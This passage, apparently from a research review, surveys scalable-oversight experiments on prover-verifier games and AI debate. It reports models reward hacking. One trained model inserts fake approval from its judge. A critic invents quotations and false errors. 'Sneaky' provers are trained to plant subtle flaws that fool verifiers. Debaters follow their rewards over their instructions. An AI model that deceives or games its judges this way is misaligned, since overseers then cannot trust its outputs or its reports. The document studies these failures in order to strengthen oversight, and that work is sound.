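| Prover-estimator debate | Bob's computing power is comparable to Alice's | Honest play wins if Alice has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims |
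| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | Morgana finds misleading features about as well as Merlin finds helpful ones | Training makes Merlin helpful and Morgana deceptive |
| One prover, robust computation | The prover can run the whole procedure | None |

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

All of these protocols except Merlin-Arthur classifiers take the person's final answers as the standard of truth. Repeated questioning helps if mistakes are random. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of answering correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote to make a computation robust, but a vote would make errors from a shared misconception more likely.

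In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving identify systematic human errors as a weak point of debate. The theory typically treats a debate as a path through a tree of questions, with a human judge answering the question at the end. If judges are wrong about 1% of these final questions, a debater defending a false claim gains by steering the debate towards one of them, although a randomly chosen path would rarely reach one. The opponent gains nothing by telling the truth there, because the judge won't believe it. Competition then rewards both debaters for learning the judge's misconceptions.

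The problem may be manageable because a procedure can reach the right conclusion despite some wrong answers. If its conclusion rests on many separate judgements, a dishonest debater has to find many errors that all favour the same side. Hilton and Irving discuss ways to strengthen the protocol along these lines, but present them as only a partial remedy. Another approach assumes that people are mostly right about the questions they ordinarily meet, and has the protocol report uncertainty when a debate leads to very different questions. However, the protocol may then give no answer on the unfamiliar questions for which people most need help.

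*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that debate would solve outer alignment if combined with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a training objective that matches what people want.

People disagree sharply about how likely researchers are to meet such requirements in time. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them, probably cannot align superintelligent AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

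Although Irving disagrees, he is not confident in the existing protocols. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work even in a toy mathematical model of a superintelligent system, and that no current method is certain to work at that scale. Resolution plans to look for such proofs, and for proofs of failure, with heavy use of AI. Irving expects theory to suit automation because a computer can check a proof, so a model can be rewarded for writing one without having to persuade a judge.

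## Experiments in which the verifier learns from true labels

Only experiments can show whether training reaches the good equilibria. They are easiest to run on tasks with known answers, because the experimenter can use the true labels to train the verifier and then to count how often a prover fools it.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind in 2021, on two small tasks. One was the erasure-channel game from their theory, which neural networks played using 16 tokens, of which only "0" and "1" proved anything. The other, FindThePlus, used 10-by-10 grids of red and blue squares, and each grid contained a 3-by-3 plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour of the plus but could look at only part of the grid, so it needed the prover's advice on where to look.

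Some verifiers were trained against a prover rewarded for a "yes" whatever the truth, and others alongside a cooperative prover rewarded when the verifier was right. Each verifier was then frozen and attacked, either by training the prover further to win acceptance or by optimising its messages directly. The adversarially trained verifiers scored 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 in the fourth, which used optimised messages in FindThePlus, while the cooperatively trained verifiers scored 0 in all four. Every verifier still accepted every true claim.

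The paper's tables label these scores precision, but the captions label them specificity, which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. A precision of zero is impossible in the erasure game, because half the claims are true and a verifier that accepts all the true ones has a precision of at least 50%, even if it also accepts every false one. If these scores are specificity, the cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every false claim the attackers gave them.

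The verifiers trained with provers whose interests fully matched their own had no soundness, because they had never seen a false argument in training. Like Merlin and Arthur without Morgana, a cooperative pair can settle on a private code that fails once a prover tries to mislead the verifier. In the erasure game, an adversarial prover would send the code for 1 every time, so a verifier trained against one has to rely on tokens that can't be used to mislead it. In FindThePlus, the adversarial prover pointed to the plus when it was the right colour and otherwise to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to check the patch and reject it when it wasn't a plus of the right colour.

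Both tasks have a simple checking rule that a small network can carry out, so these results are weak evidence about tasks where checking is hard.

### Graphs and code

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on a slightly harder task, deciding whether two graphs of about ten points each are isomorphic. Both players used graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring points, one step per layer. The prover had five layers and the verifier two. The researchers chose the 10,000 pairs so that a two-layer network could not solve some of them, which put a known limit on the accuracy the verifier could reach alone.

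Only the verifier in Hammond and Adam-Day's nip protocol, which questions one prover over several rounds, gained from the exchange. It learned to recognise isomorphic pairs almost perfectly. As they acknowledge, the task suits this protocol. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph, ask for its counterpart in the other and check whether the two points look alike. A verifier that can't send messages can't do this, and a second prover makes the method harder to learn. So a network can discover a useful line of questioning from rewards alone, but the comparison is a poor guide to which protocol is best for other tasks.

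Their main experiment used the dataset of correct and subtly broken programs, which has two programs for each of 4,877 coding problems. GPT-4o models were the provers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini models were the verifiers. Training took eight rounds of expert iteration, in which a model plays many games and the researchers then fine-tune the original model on the games that earned it a reward.

Every protocol beat a verifier trained to judge the code alone. The largest gains in accuracy, around 11%, came from nip and from mnip, its version with two provers. Hammond and Adam-Day also had the verifier judge each test program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these failures than the lone verifier, and mnip had the fewest. But this test used the provers from training, so it is a weaker check on soundness than the 2021 attacks on frozen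 verifiers.

Even before any training, the verifier judged programs more accurately at all three levels of difficulty when it could question the prover. Some of the benefit therefore comes from access to a stronger model and not from the incentives of the game, which makes the 11% harder to interpret.

The lone verifier was also a weak baseline because it accepted few programs to begin with, and expert iteration made it accept even fewer. Suppose it accepts 20 of 100 correct programs and rejects 95 of 100 broken ones. The next round trains on these 115 correct verdicts, 83% of which are "reject", although half the programs are correct. The verifier in debate had the same problem.

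Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some of the games. The share of such games started at 80% and fell steadily to zero. This made the lone verifier much more accurate, probably because it resembles ordinary supervised training, but had only a small effect on the average accuracy of the interactive protocols. The advantage of having a prover therefore depends heavily on how well researchers train the lone verifier. The change also reduced persistent failures in every protocol, and debate did particularly well on this measure.

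Training the verifier on true labels doesn't prevent every collapse. *V₁* (2026) trains one model both to write solutions and to score them, using true test results for both rewards. The paper warns that if the model earns rewards for judging pairs of wrong solutions, it can fall into an "empty solution loop", in which it writes blank or trivially wrong solutions because these are easy to score correctly. Here too, the problem arises because the prover benefits when the verifier succeeds.

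### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the game could make a model's solutions easier for people to check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can grade. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover was pretrained with about a thousand times as much compute as the verifier.

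The helpful and sneaky provers were a single model with two different prompts. The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, in a solution that otherwise stays detailed and coherent. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and reads solutions written by the base model and by provers from earlier rounds. Half are correct. It learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
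2. The prover also starts from its original weights. It writes solutions in both roles, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raises its reward against the new verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Only the data carry over from one round to the next. A trick that fooled one verifier becomes a training example for the next one, so the sneaky prover has to find another. The prover and the verifier also train on separate sets of problems.

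OpenAI's examples show how the sneaky prover's tricks changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the prover set up the problem correctly but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By round 3, its arithmetic was sound, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. In later rounds, the average portion was rated higher but the worst portion in each solution still scored very low, so the errors had become confined to a single place.

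The verifiers became harder to fool. To test them, the researchers trained new provers only in the sneaky role, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps each one needed to find an exploit. The count rose over the rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

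Verifiers from later rounds also picked correct solutions more often when choosing among the helpful prover's solutions. In this test, a verifier picks the solution it rates highest from a large set in which half are correct. A large set makes the test harder because it is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier overrates.

Neither test establishes soundness. Kirchner and colleagues note that they have no simple way to check a verifier against every sneaky prover in the model family, and that their attacks were far from complete. Their results are better read as an estimate of how much computing an attacker would need to fool the verifier.

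### Three rewards for the prover

The equilibrium theorem of Kirchner and colleagues sets two conditions on the prover's reward: a solution that fits the prover's role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and the more convincing of two solutions that fit must earn more. The researchers tried one reward that meets both conditions and two that don't. In the table, V is the verifier's score, and s is V minus its average over a batch of solutions to the same problem.

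| Reward | If the solution fits the role | If it doesn't | Meets the conditions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-gated convincingness | V | −2 | Yes | No steady gain in the verifier's robustness |
| Signed relative convincingness | s if s > 0, otherwise −1 | −s if s > 0, otherwise −1 | No | Sturdier verifiers and more legible solutions |
| Convincingness alone | V | V | No | Somewhat sturdier verifiers, no detectable gain for human readers |

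Suppose the average score is zero, and the helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores −0.3 and an incorrect one that scores 0.3. The gated reward is −0.3 for the correct solution and −2 for the incorrect one, so the correct solution earns more. The signed reward is −1 for the correct solution and −0.3 for the incorrect one, so the incorrect solution earns more because it is more convincing, even though it doesn't fit the prover's role. This breaks the first condition.

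Yet training went better with the signed reward. Under the gated reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the number began to rise only in round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles came to write in different styles, which would give the verifier a "tell" to rely on instead of checking the mathematics.

They tested for such differences by training a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. Under the signed reward, its score (0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation) came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. Under the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart.

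The theorem doesn't rule out such a tell, because a verifier that relies on style is far from equilibrium. A sneaky prover that found its best response would copy the helpful style, but in practice training stops long before that. So a reward can have the right equilibria and still give the verifier poor training examples before it reaches them. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the researchers tuned the mix of training data for the signed reward and reused it for the gated one. They also say that the gated reward may need more rounds.

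A prover rewarded only for convincingness has no assigned role, and its reward is the verifier's score. True labels affect the prover only through the verifier's training. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then trained the next verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run. Accuracy generally took longer to fall in later rounds, so the verifiers were becoming more robust. But they were not always robust to provers trained with the other two rewards.

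### How strong the verifier should be

The results changed little when the verifier's compute varied between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's. Training went wrong when the ratio was lower or higher than that.

A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute rewarded nonsense. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeatedly promised to introduce "useful notations", began counting in dollars and concluded that he paid $385. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust over successive rounds.

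Kirchner and colleagues offer a reason for each failure. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the argument. If the verifier closely resembles the prover, the sneaky prover may find it easier to predict the verifier's mistakes. A strong verifier may also be able to follow terse or tangled solutions, so the prover has no need to make them clear. The researchers caution that poor settings could instead explain both results.

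These findings suggest that the strongest available verifier may not be the best choice. Larger verifiers were generally harder to exploit, but a verifier also stands in for the human reader, so it has to need the same help that a person needs.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

The main human study tested whether solutions written for a small model were also clearer to people. Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They left out four contractors who did no better than chance and analysed 15,983 judgements. The solutions came from the base model, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a prover trained only to get the right answer.

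The solutions from the prover trained only for correctness became harder to check as training went on. They grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, contractors made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones. They also took longer.

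By contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly after each round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the base model's, though the prover had become much more accurate. The prover had received no reward for pleasing people, so this legibility came from the game with the small verifier.

Part of the contrast may come from the scoring. A program labelled each solution by its final answer, but the instructions asked people to judge the whole solution. Someone who rejected garbled reasoning that ended in the right number would have been marked wrong. This would exaggerate the decline for the prover trained only on correctness, though it can't easily explain why people also slowed down.

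A more important limit is that the incorrect solutions in the main study were mistakes by provers that were trying to be right, so the study doesn't measure how well people resist deception.

The only evidence on whether tricks developed against a small model also work on people comes from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, which suggests that the tricks do work on people. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also have caused the decline, and practice could have made it look smaller than it would otherwise have been.

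The same pilot produced two other results with human judges. In one, people found solutions no easier to judge after the prover was trained only to be convincing. The other concerns the prover trained against a verifier of its own size. Kirchner and colleagues caution that the study may be flawed, and none of the three results is strong evidence on its own.

### The price of legibility

Training against the verifier made the prover less accurate than training for correctness alone. OpenAI reports that the prover trained against the verifier improved half as much as the one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee give accuracies of roughly 60% for the first and 80% for the second. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

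The comparison may overstate the loss. Stopping the correctness-only training early would have given a less accurate but more legible prover, although the researchers know of no principled way to choose when to stop. The helpful prover also had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so making the explanation clearer could interfere with the reasoning.

Some evidence from other models points to a similar conflict. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took about 84,000 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before it answers) from 12 openly available models. They gave weaker models the beginning of each trace and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Across models and tasks, there was a weak negative correlation (−0.39) between a model's accuracy and how useful its traces were to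 the weaker models.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 for the usefulness of its traces, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. A capable model can therefore write traces that help a weaker one. Usefulness differs from checkability, since a trace that leads a weak model to the right answer may not help it notice a wrong one.

Joint training with a critic can raise accuracy rather than reduce it. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a reasoner together with a discriminator, a second model that earns rewards for detecting errors in the reasoning. The reasoner earns more for consistent steps that lead to correct answers. This training raised two small models' scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by 7.3 and 10.0 points. It differs from Kirchner's training in at least two ways that could explain the gain: the reasoner never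 has to play a deceptive role, and the discriminator gives it feedback on individual steps.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps the reward for correct answers and adds a discriminator trained on human demonstrations, so the model also has to write as people do. This method matched the accuracy gains of training on correctness alone in three domains, and it reduced reward hacking. Unlike a prover-verifier game, it needs good human solutions. Writing that resembles human work could also be easier to read without being easier to check.

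### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to turn its rough working into a proof. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They train the solver only for correct answers and then keep it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working for a small verifier. In its faithful role the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it writes an argument for a wrong one.

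The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the systems scored as follows:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover that both solves and explains | 22.3% |

The scores of the solver and the full system differ by one problem, so separation almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. But the design nearly guarantees this result, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to repeat it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. Any system that copied the answers would have scored about the same, regardless of its explanations.

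The comparison with the combined prover (56.9% against 22.3%) is also less clear than it looks. The combined prover achieved only about 27% of the solver's improvement over the original model, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee stopped training it at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one, but trained the translator for eight rounds. They also changed several details of the original method. They acknowledge that the combined prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, and that this could have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

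Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check, which is what matters. They report that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translation from round 8 states that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the addition to see which answer is right, whereas the longer translation from before training had written it out.

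This example shows how a shorter solution can score well with a small verifier while leaving more work for a person, though one example can't show that the translations got worse in general. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, a much smaller gap in ability than the one that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee also tried a verifier a third of that size and saw little improvement in legibility.

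The reward used in the experiment also departs from the theorem. In theory, the faithful translator should make all of the solver's answers as convincing as possible, including the wrong ones. In the experiment, when the solver was wrong and a translation scored above average, the translation's reward fell as it became more convincing. This gives the translator an incentive to leave wrong answers looking doubtful, which is better for the reader but requires true labels for the solver's answers during training.

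### Training a model to deceive

These methods make a verifier robust by training a capable model to mislead it. Hammond and Adam-Day warn in their ethics statement that training powerful systems to be as persuasive as possible, even towards other AI systems, could lead to the manipulation of people.

The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues gives some support to this worry. The pilot study suggests that the sneaky prover's errors got harder for people to spot. The helpful prover's accuracy also dropped near the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. If so, training to deceive was already making the model less accurate in its helpful role on the same kind of problem.

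The main reply is that a verifier needs deceptive arguments to train on. In the 2021 experiments, verifiers trained only with cooperative provers accepted every false claim from an attacker. Removing the deceptive prover would leave the verifier vulnerable to any model that learned to deceive for some other reason. This is a reason to include deceptive arguments in the training data, but the model that writes them doesn't have to be the one people will use.

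In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune separate copies of a model, one to corrupt single steps in a correct solution and the other to find the errors. The second copy never learns to deceive, and its accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Instead of having people label the steps, the method has another model complete the solution several times from each version of a step. A corruption counts as an error only if the original step led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the corrupted step never did. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a similar contest between a model that corrupts steps and one that detects the changes.

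Kim and Lee's solver also never plays the sneaky role, although their translator does. By contrast, in the games of Anil and colleagues and of Hammond and Adam-Day, one prover argues for acceptance whether the claim is true or false, so the same model supplies the proofs and learns to mislead.

Using a separate model for the deceptive prover also has drawbacks. Someone has to keep the deceptive model secure, though Kirchner and colleagues suggest it could produce flawed solutions for training critics. Two models may also develop different styles more easily than one model with two prompts, and a verifier that can recognise the deceptive model's style learns little about errors.

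A milder option is to plant errors without training a deceiver, as Hammond and Adam-Day did by prompting GPT-4o-mini to insert bugs. But planted errors don't adapt to the verifier's weaknesses, so they are a poor substitute for an adversary that searches for those weaknesses.

Kirchner and colleagues also worry that rewarding a model in the honest role for how its reasoning looks may teach it to hide its intentions, a problem known as deceptive alignment. They suggest leaving the original reasoning alone and training only the translation. Kim and Lee's design does this, but the person then reads a justification written afterwards, which may be quite different from the reasoning that produced the answer.

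The objection is stronger if deceptive habits spread to unrelated tasks. A direct test would measure a model's honesty on such tasks before and after sneaky training. Kirchner and colleagues trained and tested on a single dataset of mathematics problems, so their results don't show whether the habits spread.

### Questions without labels

Kirchner and colleagues use true labels to correct the verifier, to determine which solutions fit the prover's role, and to check whether anything has gone wrong. True labels are not available for any of these purposes when nobody can answer the question.

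The loss of true labels for checking results is easy to underestimate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which a model makes a series of replacements and a faulty verifier checks only the last pair. A response that gets only the last pair right earns the same reward as a correct one. The researchers can tell them apart because they also have labels for every replacement. Without those labels, a rising reward would look like success even if the model were learning to get only the last pair right.

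A verifier can also fail on questions beyond its knowledge without any outward sign. *Trust but Verify* reports that on difficult chemistry and physics questions, the answers a language-model verifier accepted were more accurate than the ones it rejected. On Humanity's Last Exam, this gap nearly disappeared and the verdicts were close to chance. The verifier still accepted some answers and rejected others, so the failure could be detected only by checking its verdicts against the answer key.

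Kirchner and colleagues hope that a prover trained to be legible on labelled questions will stay legible on others, especially if the training covers many subjects. They did not test this. Researchers could test it by training on easy questions and keeping the labels of harder ones for the final evaluation. A good result would make the hope more credible, but somebody would already have answered even the harder questions. The questions for which people most need a prover may lack whatever made those questions possible to check.

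When the researchers rewarded the prover only for being convincing, its accuracy fell below 20% while its solutions became more convincing to the verifier. The researchers could then use true labels to train a better verifier for the next round. Without labels, they would have had only the verifier's rising scores to judge its solutions by.

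## Experiments in which models train against a fixed judge

If nobody can supply true labels, a developer can train the prover on the verdicts of a fixed judge. When the judge is a language model, this is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Unlike the verifiers in the experiments with labels, a fixed judge is not trained to correct its mistakes, so a trick that works once can keep earning reward for the rest of the run.

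Suppose a judge accepts 85% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones. A prover that is right 70% of the time earns an average reward of 0.69, and it could earn 0.85 by never making a mistake. Suppose also that the judge accepts 95% of solutions that end with a confident remark about how thoroughly the prover checked them, whether they are right or wrong. The prover then gains more from adding the remark than from eliminating its mistakes. Once it adds the remark every time, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same average reward, so training no longer favors correct ones.

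Debate is one proposed remedy, but the opposing debater also earns its reward by convincing the judge, so it may learn to mislead the judge too.

### What an opponent adds without training

Most early studies of debate between language models didn't train the debaters. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about long passages that only the debaters could read, and found that debate helped the judge more than consultancy did. A Google DeepMind study from the same year used tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge could see all the material, and found smaller and less consistent gains. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters passing on evidence the judge lacked,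 rather than from helping it check an argument.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with trained debaters, while training a lone consultant to persuade brought no such gain. However, a judge that heard a separate consultant for each answer did almost as well as one that watched a debate. They also told each debater which answer to defend, so the study couldn't show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate.

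Elasky and colleagues let the prover write its own answer and the critic decide whether to agree. They tested five pairings of a stronger model, which played both prover and critic, with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge's score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals changed almost nothing.

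In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge worked through the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. In a sample of correct verdicts, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, their effects can't be separated. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both before using debate to produce rewards, but comparing the critic's skill with the judge's requires some labelled examples.

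These critics were not trained to win, so the study measures how much a capable critic can help a judge before the critic learns to manipulate the judge.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained both sides of a debate against a fixed judge. Alice writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, Bob writes a critique, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It can solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than Alice can at the start of training, but Alice soon overtakes it.

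The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each exchange. If r is the share in Alice's favour, Alice earns r and Bob earns 1 − r, so six favourable verdicts give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Neither payoff uses the true label. The researchers had the correct answer to every problem, but they used it only for measurement in the main debate and single-player runs. They also trained a comparison model directly on correct answers to estimate how well the method could do with a perfect judge.

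To measure how closely the verdicts followed the truth, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 incorrect ones. Its score is 0.58. If it later accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 22 of the incorrect ones, Alice's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96, but the judge's score falls to 0.24. Kenton and colleagues treat such a fall as the sign of reward hacking.

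| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Reward | Judge's correlation with the truth | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 72.6% | Keeps rising | Falls steadily | Falls |
| Alice against Bob | 74.7% | Rises less | Stable for much longer | Holds |
| Alice on correct answers | 77.3% | Does not depend on a judge | Not applicable | Levels off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The stability after the peak is probably more valuable than the extra two points. A developer without labels can't tell when accuracy peaks, so if it reaches 72.6% and then declines, they will usually end up with a less accurate model than that.

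When Alice trained alone, she began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds new ones. Letter 8 of 9 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing whatever letters remain. Alice answered 128 and added made-up approval from Bob and the judge, and the real judge accepted the solution. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

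These habits did not appear in Alice's late solutions when she trained against Bob, although she still took shortcuts. In one debate, she found the minimum of an expression by using a value that the variables could never produce. Bob pointed this out in a short paragraph, and the judge checked his claim and ruled against her.

Tricks that work on a judge also seem to transfer easily to new problems. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a language-model judge than when it came from checking against correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from just a few problems where the trick is rewarded.

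The size of the benefit is uncertain. The comparison rests on three runs of Alice alone, four debate runs with different settings, and one run on correct answers. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent evidence.

The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could delay reward hacking even if Bob contributed nothing. However, accuracy in debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. Matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both players had largely stopped improving by then. Training Alice alone at the lower learning rate would be a cleaner test of Bob's effect.

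The team tried two simpler remedies without an opponent, and both did worse than ordinary training of Alice alone. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy later fell sharply.

### Weaker judges and hostile instructions

To test debate with a less able judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. With these limits, the judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest when Alice trained alone, more slowly when Bob replied, and held up best when Alice could also answer Bob's critique. With this rebuttal, the weakened judge had nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge had without one. The rebuttal did not improve the normal judge's accuracy.

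The transcripts are less reassuring than the scores. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said that she had misread the problem, and these tactics easily swayed the weakened judge. Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. The extra round still helped, perhaps because it drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

Several results show that the players followed their rewards over their instructions. Bob is usually prompted to confirm correct solutions and told that misleading the judge is a failure of his role. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding makes the judge more likely to side with Alice. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest case against Alice, led to the same behaviour.

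The same effect can also favour truth. In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to reach a wrong answer and hide the error. Her accuracy started much lower, and her output sometimes revealed the instruction, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training raised her to about the same peak accuracy as with the normal prompt, whether or not she faced Bob. This was probably because the judge, though flawed, accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones, so solving the problem was the easiest way to win.

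When the team also told Bob to make the weakened judge reach wrong verdicts, he kept inventing errors throughout training. Alice still reached roughly her usual peak, although the judge's verdicts were worse. As Kenton and colleagues say, this is a mild test. A model that had acquired a deceptive goal during earlier training might not drop it as readily as it would drop an instruction in a prompt.

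The researchers also tested whether true labels would help Bob do better. With Alice's weights frozen, they rewarded one version of Bob for classifying her answers correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. So Bob's ability to recognise errors was not the main obstacle. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

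### Why the critic needed a word limit

The main results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on Bob's critiques. Bob can reason privately at any length, but he is penalised for each visible word above the limit. In preliminary experiments without the limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost all prompts, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed.

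Alice can learn from a harsh critic, but only if correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones. Here are three invented cases, in which 75% of her solutions are correct:

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Alice's gain from being right | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 80% |
| Harsh | 40% | 5% | 0.35 | 54% |
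| Dominant | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 26% |

The harsh critic makes the judge much less accurate but hardly changes Alice's incentive to be right. The dominant critic almost removes that incentive, because her reward is close to zero whatever she writes.

This helps explain why Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate a critic that lies. They plan to keep only Alice's first solution at deployment and discard Bob, whom they compare to a lawyer arguing a case as strongly as possible whether or not it is just. They think a solution that survives such an attack is more likely to be sound. The argument holds as long as Bob's attacks succeed more often against wrong solutions than against right ones. If he learns an attack that works equally well on both, his attacks no longer help distinguish them.

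Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can do harm. It should do little harm when an error lies in one step that the judge can check, which is the situation debate theory tries to create by narrowing a dispute to a single point. In this experiment, though, the judge has to rule on Alice's final answer, which may be right even if her reasoning has a gap. The judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out. A longer critique that derived the correct answer could then be useful, but the limit discourages it.

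A word limit also fixes only one of the judge's weaknesses. Bob still used bold text and capital letters and insisted that Alice's errors were catastrophic. With a limit of 150 words, he was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

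Choosing the right restraint may be difficult without labels. Even a developer who knows none of the answers could notice a critic that wins nearly every debate. A critic that wins 60% of debates is harder to assess, because that result is good only if most solutions are wrong.

### A critic that misled the judge

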